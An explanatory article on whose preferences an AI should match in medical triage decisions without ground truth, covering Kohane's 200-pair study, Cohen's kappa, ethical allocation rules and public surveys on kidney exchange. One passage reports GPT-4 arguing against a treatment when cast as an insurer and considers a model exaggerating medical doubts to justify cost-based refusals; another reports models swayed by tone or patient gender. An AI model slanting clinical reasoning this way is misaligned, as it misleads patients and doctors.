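# Choosing whose preferences an AI should follow in high-stakes decisions with no agreed right answer

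## What does it mean for a decision to have no ground truth?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as people want. On many tasks, people can check the result afterwards, such as whether a program runs or a weather forecast comes true. Other decisions, including some that doctors make every day, have serious consequences but can't be checked this way, and competent people who look at the same case choose differently. Anyone aligning a system for these decisions must first settle whose choices it should match.

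*Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) begins with a small example. A primary care doctor has one 30-minute appointment free tomorrow, and an administrator wants the doctor to see two patients as soon as possible. One is a 58-year-old man with osteoporosis and high cholesterol, who takes a drug for each. The other is a 72-year-old man whose diabetes is poorly controlled, with an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) of 9.2% despite metformin and insulin. Some doctors would go by urgency, others would favour the younger man because he has more years to gain, and others would try to spare the health system an expensive hospital stay.

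The doctor must choose between "see patient 1 first" and "see patient 2 first". This is a categorical decision, a choice of one option from a short fixed list. It is also triage, which means deciding who receives care first, or at all, when clinicians cannot treat everyone at once. Kohane describes each patient by a list of attributes (age, sex, diseases, drugs, laboratory values) and writes the doctor's judgement as a function *f* that takes two patients and returns 1 if the first should be seen first and 2 if the second should. A rule that gives a choice for every case is a preference function. It may be written down or exist only in a doctor's habits of judgement.

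Writing *f* down is hard even with few attributes, because they interact. How much a patient's age matters depends on everything else in the record. In Kohane's example, a two-week-old with heart valve disease would typically go ahead of a 50-year-old with the same condition, but a six-year-old with mildly abnormal blood fats would probably wait behind a 50-year-old with an untreated case.

The target is the preference function that developers or evaluators choose as their reference. In the narrow sense used for decisions like these, aligning a system means bringing its choices closer to the target. Medical papers often call the target the gold standard, which can mislead because a gold standard may exist without a ground truth, an answer that is correct whoever judges the case. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) explain in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that the gold standard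 for kidney function is a direct measurement of the filtration rate, which doctors usually replace with an easier estimate from a blood test. That estimate can be wrong because the kidney has a real filtration rate. In Kohane's study the gold standard is a list of one clinician's choices, and there may be no ground truth for the appointment.

### Why the check may be missing

DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) reports that Matt Turek, who managed a programme on algorithms for medical triage at the US military research agency, called a decision difficult when people with a record of good judgement disagree about it and nobody can point to a correct answer. Lack of time, uncertainty about the facts and conflicts between values add to the difficulty. These problems often occur together, but it is useful to distinguish them because more evidence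 would resolve some and not others.

Sometimes nobody ever sees how the rejected option would have turned out. After a cardiac arrest, for example, doctors may restart the patient's heart but conclude, after some days of coma, that recovery is hopeless. If the family then agrees to withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody can tell from the death whether the doctors were right. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, followed 2,391 comatose patients at one US centre. For 1,431 of them, the outcome under full treatment stayed unknown because they died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest, where limits on treatment may also have contributed. The share of the whole group with a good outcome is 26% if researchers count all 1,431 as patients who could not have recovered, and 86% if they count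 them all as possible recoveries.

Elmer and colleagues asked 38 international experts, in groups of three or four per case, to estimate what each patient's chances would have been if treatment had continued. In 518 cases every reviewer put the chance below 1%, in 227 every reviewer put it at 1% or more, and in the other 686 (47.9%) the reviewers were split. Nobody can check those estimates either. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, trained prediction models on similar expert guesses and warn against treating them as ground truth, since disagreement among the experts may reflect real uncertainty and not just error. Moving their model's estimates closer to the experts' guesses generally made the model less accurate on patients with known outcomes.

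More data will not necessarily supply a missing ground truth. Labels are the recorded answers used to train or test a model, and *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) distinguishes missing labels that researchers can recover by collecting more evidence from those that nobody can ever know. The study compared ten defensible ways of filling in the unknowable outcomes after cardiac arrest. The resulting models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes, so ordinary testing would not have exposed their disagreement about the other patients. For 19.6% of those other patients, at least one method predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%.

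The gap also appears in less dramatic settings. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes what researchers who study diagnostic tests call verification bias. If only some patients get the definitive test, estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy rest on a group that doctors had already selected. Shen and colleagues list triage as an instance, since a triage decision can determine whether a patient ever gets the test that would have supplied the answer. If the doctor in Kohane's example sees the 72-year-old, and the 58-year-old breaks a hip a week later, nobody will learn whether an earlier visit would have prevented it.

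In other cases, the truth emerges only after someone has had to choose. Over 70% of US emergency departments sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level I (most critically ill) to level V. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examined 915 patients later diagnosed with subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Triage staff had put 359 of them (39.2%) at level III, the middle of the scale. Fewer than half of the 915 had headache as a main complaint. A later diagnosis can show that a patient needed faster care, but not that the nurse reasoned badly from what was visible on arrival. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) draws the general distinction between a good decision and a good outcome, which depends partly on luck.

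Judgments made in hindsight can also be wrong. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* reports that 32.2% of 5.3 million emergency visits were mistriaged, with 3.3% rated too low in urgency (undertriaged) and 28.9% too high (overtriaged). Such figures depend on definitions that infer the right urgency level from the care patients later received. When Sax and colleagues checked 50 of the study's records by hand, they agreed with more than 95% of the labels for undertriaged and correctly triaged patients, but with fewer than half of the labels for overtriaged patients.

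The remaining difficulty, and the one that makes the choice of target unavoidable, is that people can agree on the facts but weigh them differently. Yu and colleagues compare two boys whose doctors are considering growth hormone. The first is eight and very short for his age, with a very low hormone level and a rare mutation in the relevant gene, and treating him is uncontroversial. The second is fourteen and has always been near the 10th percentile for height, with no known cause. His doctor may weigh the rare side effects of two years of daily injections against a height gain that could be zero. The boy may feel that a possible two centimetres is worth it, and the payer may disagree with them both.

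Medical decision analysis splits such cases into probabilities (how likely a gain of two centimetres is) and utilities (how much two centimetres are worth, and to whom). A better trial would make the probabilities more precise, but the boy and the payer would still disagree just as much about the utilities. The two patients competing for tomorrow's appointment raise the same problem, since two doctors could agree on the forecasts for both men and still choose differently.

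Real cases mix these difficulties. Part of the dispute over the fourteen-year-old concerns the diagnosis, because his hormone peak of 8 is below the cut-off of 10 but above the cut-off of 7 that many countries outside the US use. Even a laboratory finding can depend on convention. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026), an essay with no new data, discusses myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly by the share of plasma cells in the bone marrow. Experienced haematologists disagree about which borderline cells to count. Gitau argues that neither side is simply wrong, because each applies a slightly different version of a standard that the profession has never fully written down.

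### Some triage decisions do have a right answer

Some triage decisions still have a right answer. Suppose an ambulance crew has diagnosed a major heart attack on the way to the hospital, and the team that opens blocked arteries is already preparing. Sax and colleagues note that this patient belongs at level I, which teaching slides from TTUHSC, a Texas medical university, reserve for people who need an immediate life-saving intervention. A system that ranked someone with a sore throat ahead of this patient would be wrong under any reasonable weighting of urgency, age or cost.

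Doctors can make mistakes on contested pairs too. A doctor who gives the appointment to the 58-year-old after misreading the other man's HbA1c as 6.2% has made an error, even though another doctor could defend the same choice on other grounds. A decision has no ground truth when more than one answer is still defensible after everyone has the facts right.

### Why pairs assume less than a ranking

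Kohane asks for a choice between two patients at a time, "without assuming a global ordering" of the values behind it. A full ranking puts every patient at some place in a single line, and anyone who has the line can read off the answer for any pair. The reverse does not hold. A doctor might put Ana ahead of Ben because her condition is more urgent, Ben ahead of Carla because he has more years to gain, and Carla ahead of Ana because an early visit would keep her out of hospital. Each choice has a sensible reason, and together they give no queue, since whoever goes first has somebody with a claim to go before them. (Groups that vote can end up in the same loop even when every member has a tidy ranking.)

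Comparing three patients in pairs takes three choices, which can form eight possible patterns. Six of these give a ranking, and the other two are circular (for example, A over B, B over C, and C over A). With four patients, only 24 of the 64 patterns give a ranking. Asking clinicians for a ranking from the start would rule out the other patterns before anyone had checked whether their choices fit one, so it is safer to collect pairwise choices.

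A set of pairwise choices leaves several things unspecified. A clinic with ten people waiting still needs a rule for turning 45 pairwise answers into an order. An answer of 1 or 2 doesn't show how strong the preference is, so a heart attack against a sore throat looks the same in the data as a near coin-flip, and Kohane's instructions ruled out ties. The definition of *f* also doesn't guarantee that the same patient is chosen when the two swap places on the page.

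### Measuring agreement

If no answer key exists, evaluators can still measure how far two deciders agree. Raw percentages are a poor guide, because two people who guess will agree on some cases anyway. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each judge the same 200 pairs of patients, with their answers split about evenly between patient 1 and patient 2.

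| | Doctor B picks patient 1 | Doctor B picks patient 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A picks patient 1 | 59 | 41 | 100 |
| Doctor A picks patient 2 | 42 | 58 | 100 |
| Total | 101 | 99 | 200 |

The doctors agree on 59 + 58 = 117 of the 200 pairs, or 58.5%. Two people guessing in these proportions would agree on half, so κ = (0.585 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.17. This means the doctors reached 17 of the 100 agreements possible beyond the 100 expected by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below it. With only 200 pairs, the estimate is imprecise, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.31.

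The correction matters most when answers are lopsided. If each doctor picked patient 1 in 180 of the 200 pairs, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance alone. Actual agreement on 170 pairs, or 85%, sounds high, but κ would also be about 0.17.

Kohane found an average κ of only 0.17 between one clinician and two of the three language models in the study before any attempt to align them. For comparison, *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which observers agreed with one another at a κ of around 0.5. On evenly split pairs, a κ of 0.5 would mean agreeing on 150 of the 200. Gitau wants developers to publish the κ among the people who labelled their data. This is sensible because a model's score against one expert means little to a reader who does not know how well a second expert would have done.

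κ can serve two different purposes in evaluating a decider. Concordance is how often two sets of decisions on the same cases agree, and when one of the sets is the target, it measures how closely a system matches the target. Consistency is how far a decider gives the same answers when the same cases come round again. Kohane computes both from repeated runs of a model. The average κ between each run and the target gives the concordance, and the average κ between every two runs gives the consistency, so three runs yield three values for each.

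People can be consistent in their own decisions and still disagree with each other. A doctor who always sees the older patient first and a colleague who always sees the younger first are both consistent, but they never agree. The cardiac arrest experts showed a milder version of this pattern. When Elmer and colleagues gave them 34 cases a second time, at least a year later and without mentioning the repeat, the median change was zero steps on a seven-step scale. Yet the experts disagreed with one another on nearly half the cases.

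High concordance with the target guarantees a minimum level of consistency between runs. If two runs of a model each match the target on 90% of pairs, they can differ from each other on at most 20%. This is because each pair has only two options, so the runs differ only when exactly one of them misses the target.

Neither measure tests whether a decision-maker's choices fit together across different cases. Helzner treats that as a separate kind of assessment, useful when nobody knows the right answers. The evaluator states a standard of coherence and checks the choices against it. Suppose a doctor always put Ana before Ben, Ben before Carla, and Carla before Ana. The doctor would be perfectly consistent and would fully match a target containing the same loop, but could not use these rankings to decide which of the three should go first.

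## Who or what can supply the target?

Evaluators can compute concordance against any list of choices, whether it comes from a doctor, a rulebook or an insurance company, so they can't use concordance to decide which list should be the target. Seven kinds of target are in use or have serious defenders: measured outcomes (such as survival or hospital admission), a protocol or severity score, an explicit ethical rule, the judgement of practising clinicians, the patient, the public, and the institution that provides or pays for care.

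These targets give different answers even about tomorrow's appointment. The 58-year-old has osteoporosis and high cholesterol, and the 72-year-old has poorly controlled diabetes. The answers below come from applying each target to the few facts known about the two men, not from measurement.

| Target | Who gets the appointment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: hospital admission within a month | The 72-year-old | High blood sugar in a man on insulin is the likelier cause of an early admission |
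| Outcome: survival gained by a visit tomorrow | No clear answer | One day makes almost no difference to either man |
| Severity score | Probably a tie | Neither man has an emergency |
| Rule: sickest first | The 72-year-old | His disease is less well controlled |
| Rule: youngest first | The 58-year-old | He has had fewer years of life |
| Rule: equal chances | Whoever wins a coin toss | Nothing about either man counts |
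| Clinicians | Split | Some go by urgency, others by years to gain |
| The patient | Possibly both | Each man may choose himself |
| The public | Probably the 58-year-old | Survey participants choosing kidney recipients tended to favour younger patients |
| The payer | Depends on who pays | An insurer saves money by hurrying whichever of its own customers would cost more if he waited |

### Outcomes and severity scores

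A measured outcome is tempting as a target because it looks like ground truth. Anyone with the records can check whether a model predicted admissions correctly, and no expert's opinion comes into it. But someone still has to decide which outcome counts and over what period. Admission within a month favours patients whose illnesses soon put them in hospital. It gives almost no weight to a hip that the 58-year-old might break in ten years, or to an illness that causes misery at home. (Developers have also trained medical systems on patients' costs and on their reported pain.)

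Predicting who will do badly also differs from predicting who will benefit. Suppose one patient has a 20% chance of admission whether or not the doctor sees him tomorrow, while an early visit would cut the 72-year-old's chance from 6% to 4%. A model trained to predict admissions would rank the first patient higher, even though the visit wouldn't lower his risk. To rank by benefit, the model would need to estimate each patient's chances both with and without the visit, but the records show only what happened under one of those conditions.

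Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, reject the idea that clinical facts or "medical need" can settle who gets scarce care. Clinical facts determine how long a patient is likely to live after a transplant, but whether a longer expected life should give someone priority is an ethical question.

A severity score or protocol settles that kind of question in advance and in the same way for everyone, which makes it easy to audit. But it doesn't help staff choose between patients it puts at the same level, and the two men waiting for the appointment would probably be among them. A score based on what staff can see on arrival also favours people whose danger is visible.

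Protocols reflect the values of whoever wrote them. Persad and colleagues found that the points systems of the United Network for Organ Sharing, which manages US organ allocation, weighted waiting time most for kidneys but weighted current severity heavily for hearts. Some transplant centres had temporarily altered or misrepresented their patients' condition to move them up the list. *Among equity and dignity*, a review of European ethical guidelines for COVID-19, found ten that balanced equity against total benefit but measured benefit differently, such as by lives saved, years of life saved, or years adjusted for their quality. A model aligned to any one of these protocols would therefore have learned one country's answer.

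### Eight ethical rules

People can at least see which values an explicit ethical rule is based on. Persad and colleagues sort the proposed rules into eight principles, two for each of four values.

| Value | Principle | Main objection | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating people equally | Lottery | Gives someone who would gain 4 months the same chance as someone who would gain 40 years | Include |
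| Treating people equally | First come, first served | Favours people with money, information and connections | Exclude |
| Favouring the worst-off | Sickest first | Ignores how much treatment will help, and people who will be sicker later | Exclude |
| Favouring the worst-off | Youngest first | Puts infants ahead of adolescents and young adults | Include |
| Maximising total benefit | Most lives saved | Ignores how long people have lived or could live | Include |
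| Maximising total benefit | Prognosis, or most life-years | Ignores who gets the extra years | Include |
| Social usefulness | Instrumental value (priority for people others depend on) | Invites abuse over which occupations count | Include only in some public health emergencies |
| Social usefulness | Reciprocity (priority for past contributions) | Requires intrusive enquiries | Include only for irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses |

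Their case against relying on any one principle depends on distinguishing insufficient principles from flawed ones. An insufficient principle leaves out something that matters morally but can still be part of a larger system. A flawed principle gives weight to something that shouldn't matter, so any system containing it has the same fault.

Most of the eight principles are insufficient on their own. Suppose doctors can save either one 20-year-old, who would live another 60 years, or three 70-year-olds, who would live another 10 years each. Counting lives favours the three older people, but counting life-years favours the young one, by 60 to 30. Persad and colleagues say both counts are relevant, but that it is unclear how to weigh them against each other.

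Their rejection of sickest-first is harder to accept, since emergency departments work that way. They imagine one liver and two patients, one acutely ill and the other with a disease that is still progressing. Giving the liver to the acutely ill patient makes sense if another liver will arrive in time for the other patient. If livers stay scarce, the other patient may end up worse off, and he will have missed out only because his illness was at an earlier stage that day. This objection has less force for a clinic appointment, because the doctor can probably see the other patient next week.

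"Worst-off first" is also ambiguous, so two developers who both accept it could build opposite targets. It can mean helping whoever is in the worst state now, which favours the 72-year-old, or whoever has lived the fewest years, which favours the 58-year-old.

Persad and colleagues propose the complete lives system, which favours younger people who have not yet lived a complete life, considers prognosis and the number of lives saved, and uses lotteries between roughly equal candidates. It gives the highest priority to people between about 15 and 40, so the 58-year-old would come ahead of the 72-year-old. However, they designed it for life-saving resources that stay scarce, such as hearts for transplant, and call it a framework, not an algorithm. It can't serve as a preference function until someone decides how much each principle counts.

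Others reject any priority for the young. John Harris argues in *Why Kill the Cabin Boy?* that a 17-year-old and a 70-year-old who both want to go on living stand to lose the same thing, "the rest of our lives", and that neither knows how long that will be. Persad and colleagues answer that age differs from race or sex because everyone passes through each stage of life. That reply is stronger for a policy that covers people's whole lives than for one introduced this year, because today's 72-year-old would have to give way to younger people without having had priority when he was young.

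Many health systems use the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which multiplies each year of life by a figure for its quality. If moderately impaired mobility scores 0.85, ten years with it count as 8.5 years in perfect health. A QALY total can rank almost any set of treatments, which makes it attractive as a target. It also gives an extra year for a wheelchair user less weight than one for a person without a disability, even if they value it equally, and it ignores how many years each person has already had. (Kohane later told models to triage by QALYs.)

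### Clinicians and patients

When a score rates cases equally, practising clinicians can still judge between them using details that nobody wrote into a rule. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses physicians as the reference for a triage benchmark of over 6,000 clinical scenarios, with 7,000 physician annotations and 225,000 responses from language models. The models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and their recommendations were more affected by changes in the text's tone or the patient's gender that left the clinical situation the same.

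The result about gender and tone would worry almost anyone, whatever the target. The result about unnecessary care depends more on whose judgement sets the standard. A physician who sends someone home is weighing a wasted visit against the risk of a missed illness, and an anxious patient may weigh them differently.

Choosing clinicians as the target still leaves open which clinicians to ask and how reliable their answers are. Their professional duties don't always settle the decision. Jonsen and Edwards, in *Resource Allocation*, quote the American Medical Association's principle that physicians owe each patient "a full measure of service and devotion", but the doctor cannot give that to both men tomorrow. Clinicians can also favor a rule for their own reasons. Persad and colleagues note that first-come, first-served spares doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it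 to a new arrival.

Letting the patient supply the target works best when the decision affects mainly that patient. Medical decision analysts have ways of turning a patient's preferences into numbers, and Yu and colleagues describe two of them. In the standard gamble, a patient chooses between living for ten years with, say, a painful hip, and a gamble that gives ten healthy years with probability *p* and death with probability 1 − *p*. The interviewer changes *p* until the patient has no preference. If that happens at *p* = 0.9, and good health counts as 1 and death as 0, the utility of life with the painful hip is:

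0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

In a time trade-off, the interviewer asks how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with the hip. An answer of nine also gives 0.9. Real patients' answers can shift with the wording of the question, and interviewing everyone takes time, so health services often use averages from population surveys. Decisions for a patient whose own figure is far from the average then follow other people's preferences.

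*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of how clinical language models respond when patients state their preferences, separates values about individual care, such as tolerance of risk, from values about allocating resources. It also proposes labels that would disclose each system's default leanings. The distinction matters for the appointment, because each man can say how much he minds waiting but has no special authority over the other's claim. If each chose himself, the target would have two answers for one pair.

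### Asking the public about kidneys

Taking the target from the public makes more sense for shared resources. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) took this approach from survey to working algorithm in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. They studied exchanges for patients whose willing donors have incompatible kidneys. An algorithm looks for swaps in which two patients each receive a kidney from the other's donor. Often several sets of swaps would produce the same number of transplants but leave different people without a kidney. Existing exchanges set priorities with weights that committees choose, often ad hoc.

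The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, which patient attributes an allocation policy should or should not consider. Age came up most often (80 said it should count, 10 that it should not), followed by health-related behaviour (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9). The instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count.

They then built eight patient profiles by combining two ages (30 or 70), two levels of drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problems, or skin cancer in remission). Another 289 people chose between every possible pair of profiles, making 28 choices each. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank was chosen in 94.0% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission in 6.4%. The younger patient wasn't always favored, since a healthy 70-year-old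 who rarely drank did better overall (56.1%) than a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission (43.5%).

To turn 8,092 choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile a score *p* and assumes that a participant picks profile *i* over profile *j* with probability:

P(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

The top profile scored 1 and the same person with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that about 81% of participants would choose to save the healthier person. A small but almost universal preference would also produce a large gap in scores, so these scores don't show that participants thought saving the healthier person was four times as important.

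The algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the scores only to choose among solutions of that size. Over 20 simulations of five years each, it matched about 61.7% of pairs, the same as an algorithm with no priorities. But it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with nearly equal weights in the same order made very little difference, so in these simulations the effect came almost entirely from the order in which the public ranked the profiles.

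Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and advise against using the weights on real patients. Their participants may not represent the public, and most had no reason to know the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. The researchers also made an important ethical choice themselves when they decided that the number of transplants should always come first. They did so because the survey had never asked participants to compare, say, two patients of one type with three of another.

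A popular answer may also be unfair to the people it ranks last. The participants penalised heavy drinking, and a patient who drank heavily could reasonably ask why strangers should judge that. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated scarce dialysis machines partly by social worth, and critics attacked their policy for favouring parents and churchgoers. But a single rule may oversimplify the public's views. In *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, Cookson and Dolan describe a study in which small groups discussed four patients competing for care and seemed to support a mixture of need, total benefit and equality.

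### The insurer and the boy who wants to be taller

An institution that pays for care has a legitimate reason to consider cost, since money spent on one patient is unavailable for others. But it may also keep what it saves. The appointment may not have a single payer either, because in the US the 72-year-old probably has Medicare, the public programme for older people, while a private company may insure the 58-year-old.

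Yu and colleagues used the case of the fourteen-year-old near the 10th percentile for height to show how far a model's answer depends on the party it represents. They gave the case to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, three times, telling it to answer as the treating physician, the insurance company or the boy's parents. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that GPT-4 recommended growth hormone when it answered as a paediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientifically grounded case for refusing it when it answered as the insurer's representative.

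This illustration shows that an instruction can supply the target after training has finished. It doesn't show how often a change of role would reverse a recommendation, which would take an experiment with many cases and repeated runs. A doctor who read only the insurer's version might find its reasoning sound and not know that the instruction had decided the outcome. The stakes are large for payers. Kohane told an audience that a 3% fall in authorisations across the system could redirect billions of dollars.

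Without an assigned role, GPT-4 would still give a default recommendation, which wouldn't be neutral because it would be shaped by the model's training data and the people who rated its answers. Yu and colleagues note that about 40 contractors did this rating for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Unless someone chooses another target, a hospital may end up using the preferences of a similar group, who rated answers without its patients in mind.

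### Preferences or the norms of a role

Choosing a person as the target leaves open what the AI should follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes six possibilities: the person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want), informed preferences (what they would want if they were rational and knew the facts), interests and values. The dispute over revealed and informed preferences matters most here because a hospital's records contain many past choices that a model could copy.

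Gabriel notes that many goals can explain the same behaviour. If a doctor's appointment log shows that patients who phone repeatedly get seen sooner, the doctor may think repeated calls are a sign of distress, or may just want the phone to stop ringing. Gabriel also notes that observed choices reveal little about situations that seldom occur, such as emergencies. Preferences can harm the people who hold them or restrict others. They also adapt to circumstances, so a patient who has spent years being told to wait may say he doesn't mind waiting.

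Informed preferences correct some of this. A doctor who misread the 72-year-old's HbA1c would presumably want the model to use the correct figure, and might reject the habit of rewarding persistent callers. Better information helps less with an insurer's reviewer whose bonus depends on refusing claims, since the reviewer could use it to refuse claims more skilfully. Drawing on Hume, Gabriel argues more generally that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a harmful one.

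Gabriel therefore turns to interests and finally to values, by which he means what the system morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or society. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that this definition is too vague to apply. It proposes treating values as the criteria people use when choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Researchers can ask people about these criteria by going through real choices with them. A doctor could then say that keeping an old man out of hospital mattered for its own sake but that a quiet phone did not.

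*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong kind of target because people construct them from reasons and values, and because preferences change over time and depend on context. The paper concludes that a system with a particular job should meet the standards appropriate to that job, and that people's preferences should serve only as evidence of what those standards require. It accepts that matching preferences can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Triage is narrow too, but it involves the sharp moral dilemmas that the paper excludes from this concession.

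They also object to adding up everyone's preferences. The usual argument for doing so is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the system and every person follow the standard axioms of expected utility, if people share the same beliefs about the facts, and if the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, its utility function must be a weighted sum. For the boy's growth hormone, that would mean:

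U = *w*₁U(boy) + *w*₂U(parents) + *w*₃U(doctor) + *w*₄U(insurer)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, but equal weighting requires a common scale for comparing the boy's two centimetres with the insurer's money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such comparisons can be made without a further ethical argument.

On the role-based view, researchers should ask doctors for a judgement about a standard ("Which patient should a doctor in this clinic see first?") rather than a preference ("Which patient would you rather see?"). Kohane recorded which patient *should* go first, so his gold standard is closer to such a judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much existing training already works this way, since human raters typically judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it.

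The view also explains how a doctor can properly recommend a treatment that an insurer's reviewer properly refuses to pay for. If the boy's policy covers growth hormone only for a diagnosed deficiency, the reviewer's job is to apply that term accurately and give honest reasons. GPT-4's change of answer would not then be a fault in itself, but it would be a fault if the model exaggerated medical doubts to justify a refusal that was based on cost.

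But an insurer could write the standards for its own reviewers, and a model might follow them perfectly while treating patients badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that everyone affected should negotiate the standards, and that the result should be justifiable to each of them on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. This would give the boy and his parents a say, which a prompt written by the insurer does not. Negotiation would be slow, and the parties would probably agree on general requirements but not on thousands of individual cases. A clinic would still need someone to apply the standards to the 58-year-old and the 72-year-old, most obviously a clinician.

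## Can one expert's judgement serve as the target?

The simplest way to use clinicians' judgement as the target is to ask only one clinician. Kohane did this in July 2024 and served as the clinician himself. Harvard Magazine calls him a "one-person expert panel".

### Kohane's 200 pairs

Kohane had GPT-4o write short descriptions of 1,800 imaginary patients, each giving an age, a sex, up to three conditions or findings, and up to two drugs. He drew 200 pairs at random and marked his own choice for each, without ties. A human annotator labelled each pair as an easy or a hard decision.

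GPT-4o, Google's Gemini Advanced and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged the same pairs. Kohane ran each model three times through its public chat page. The prompt told the model to act as an expert clinician who schedules primary care visits, and to consider how much each patient would gain from a visit one day earlier, along with other medical factors. Kohane had not yet shown the models any of his own choices.

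| Average κ | GPT-4o | Gemini Advanced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Kohane, all 200 pairs | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| With Kohane, easy pairs | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| With Kohane, hard pairs | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Between runs of the same model | −0.14 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

If the answers split about evenly between patient 1 and patient 2, a κ of 0.34 means agreement on 67% of the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, agreement was between 50% and 56%, little better than chance. GPT-4o's runs agreed with one another less often than they would by chance.

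One pair was a 43-year-old with breast cancer and a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease. GPT-4o and Claude put the cancer patient first, and their later explanations cited the seriousness of the disease and the value of early treatment. Gemini put the Alzheimer's patient first, and its explanation was that the older person was worse off. Kohane warns that explanations given afterwards don't show which principles, if any, influenced the choice.

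Gemini's lead of 0.06 is too small to show that it was closer to Kohane than the others. For a single run, the standard error of κ is roughly:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = √(0.585 × 0.415 / 200) / 0.5 ≈ 0.07

Here *p* is the observed agreement, *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance and *n* is the number of pairs. Averaging three runs reduces the error somewhat, but GPT-4o's scores varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.167) that its average is still uncertain by about 0.10. Judging by the overall averages, slightly under half of the pairs were hard, so the scores on those pairs are even less certain, and none is clearly above chance. Claude also received a slightly different prompt because it couldn't produce files for download. Kohane says nobody should use the results to rank the models, since 200 pairs are a tiny sample of the triage decisions doctors face.

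All three models matched Kohane better on a separate test of 20 pairs. He took these patients from three groups: those with well-controlled chronic conditions, those with serious illnesses that don't usually shorten life soon, and those with diseases that do, such as heart failure. His target always put the patient from the more serious group first, so a one-line rule could have given the same answers. Claude matched him on every pair in all three runs, while GPT-4o had an average κ of 0.60 and Gemini 0.41. This may be why Harvard Magazine describes Claude as consistent, although Claude's runs on the 200 mixed pairs barely agreed with each other.

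OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all three models, and nobody appears to have repeated the 200-pair test with their successors. In the closest follow-up, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), including Kohane, gave 12 models, among them Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, 50 clinical dilemmas with two reasonable options each, and asked about every case ten times. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the cases. That is far more consistent than the 2024 models, but the difference may be partly due to the tests. Kohane's earlier test used different cases and had each model work through a file of 200 pairs.

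### What one doctor offers

One advantage of a single expert is that everybody knows whose judgement the system follows. If the 58-year-old asks why he has to wait, the clinic can name a doctor, and that doctor can give reasons or admit a mistake. The target is also explicit, unlike a model's default preferences.

A doctor can also judge cases that no rule anticipated, but Kohane's test gave him little chance to do so. He had only a few lines of text about each patient and couldn't see or question any of them.

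Researchers still use a single clinician's judgement as a check. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), one clinician labelled 16 responses in which a language model had advised patients. The labels agreed closely with those from other language models (κ = 0.81), but a second clinician might have labelled the responses differently.

One doctor's judgement may be noisy, biased or idiosyncratic, and each problem calls for a different check. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* defines noise as unwanted random variability of judgement. A noisy doctor might put the 72-year-old first on Monday and the 58-year-old first on Thursday, given the same facts. Bias is a steady tendency that the doctor wouldn't defend, such as favouring patients who phone repeatedly. Asking the doctor again would reveal noise but not bias, because a biased doctor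 gives the same answer each time.

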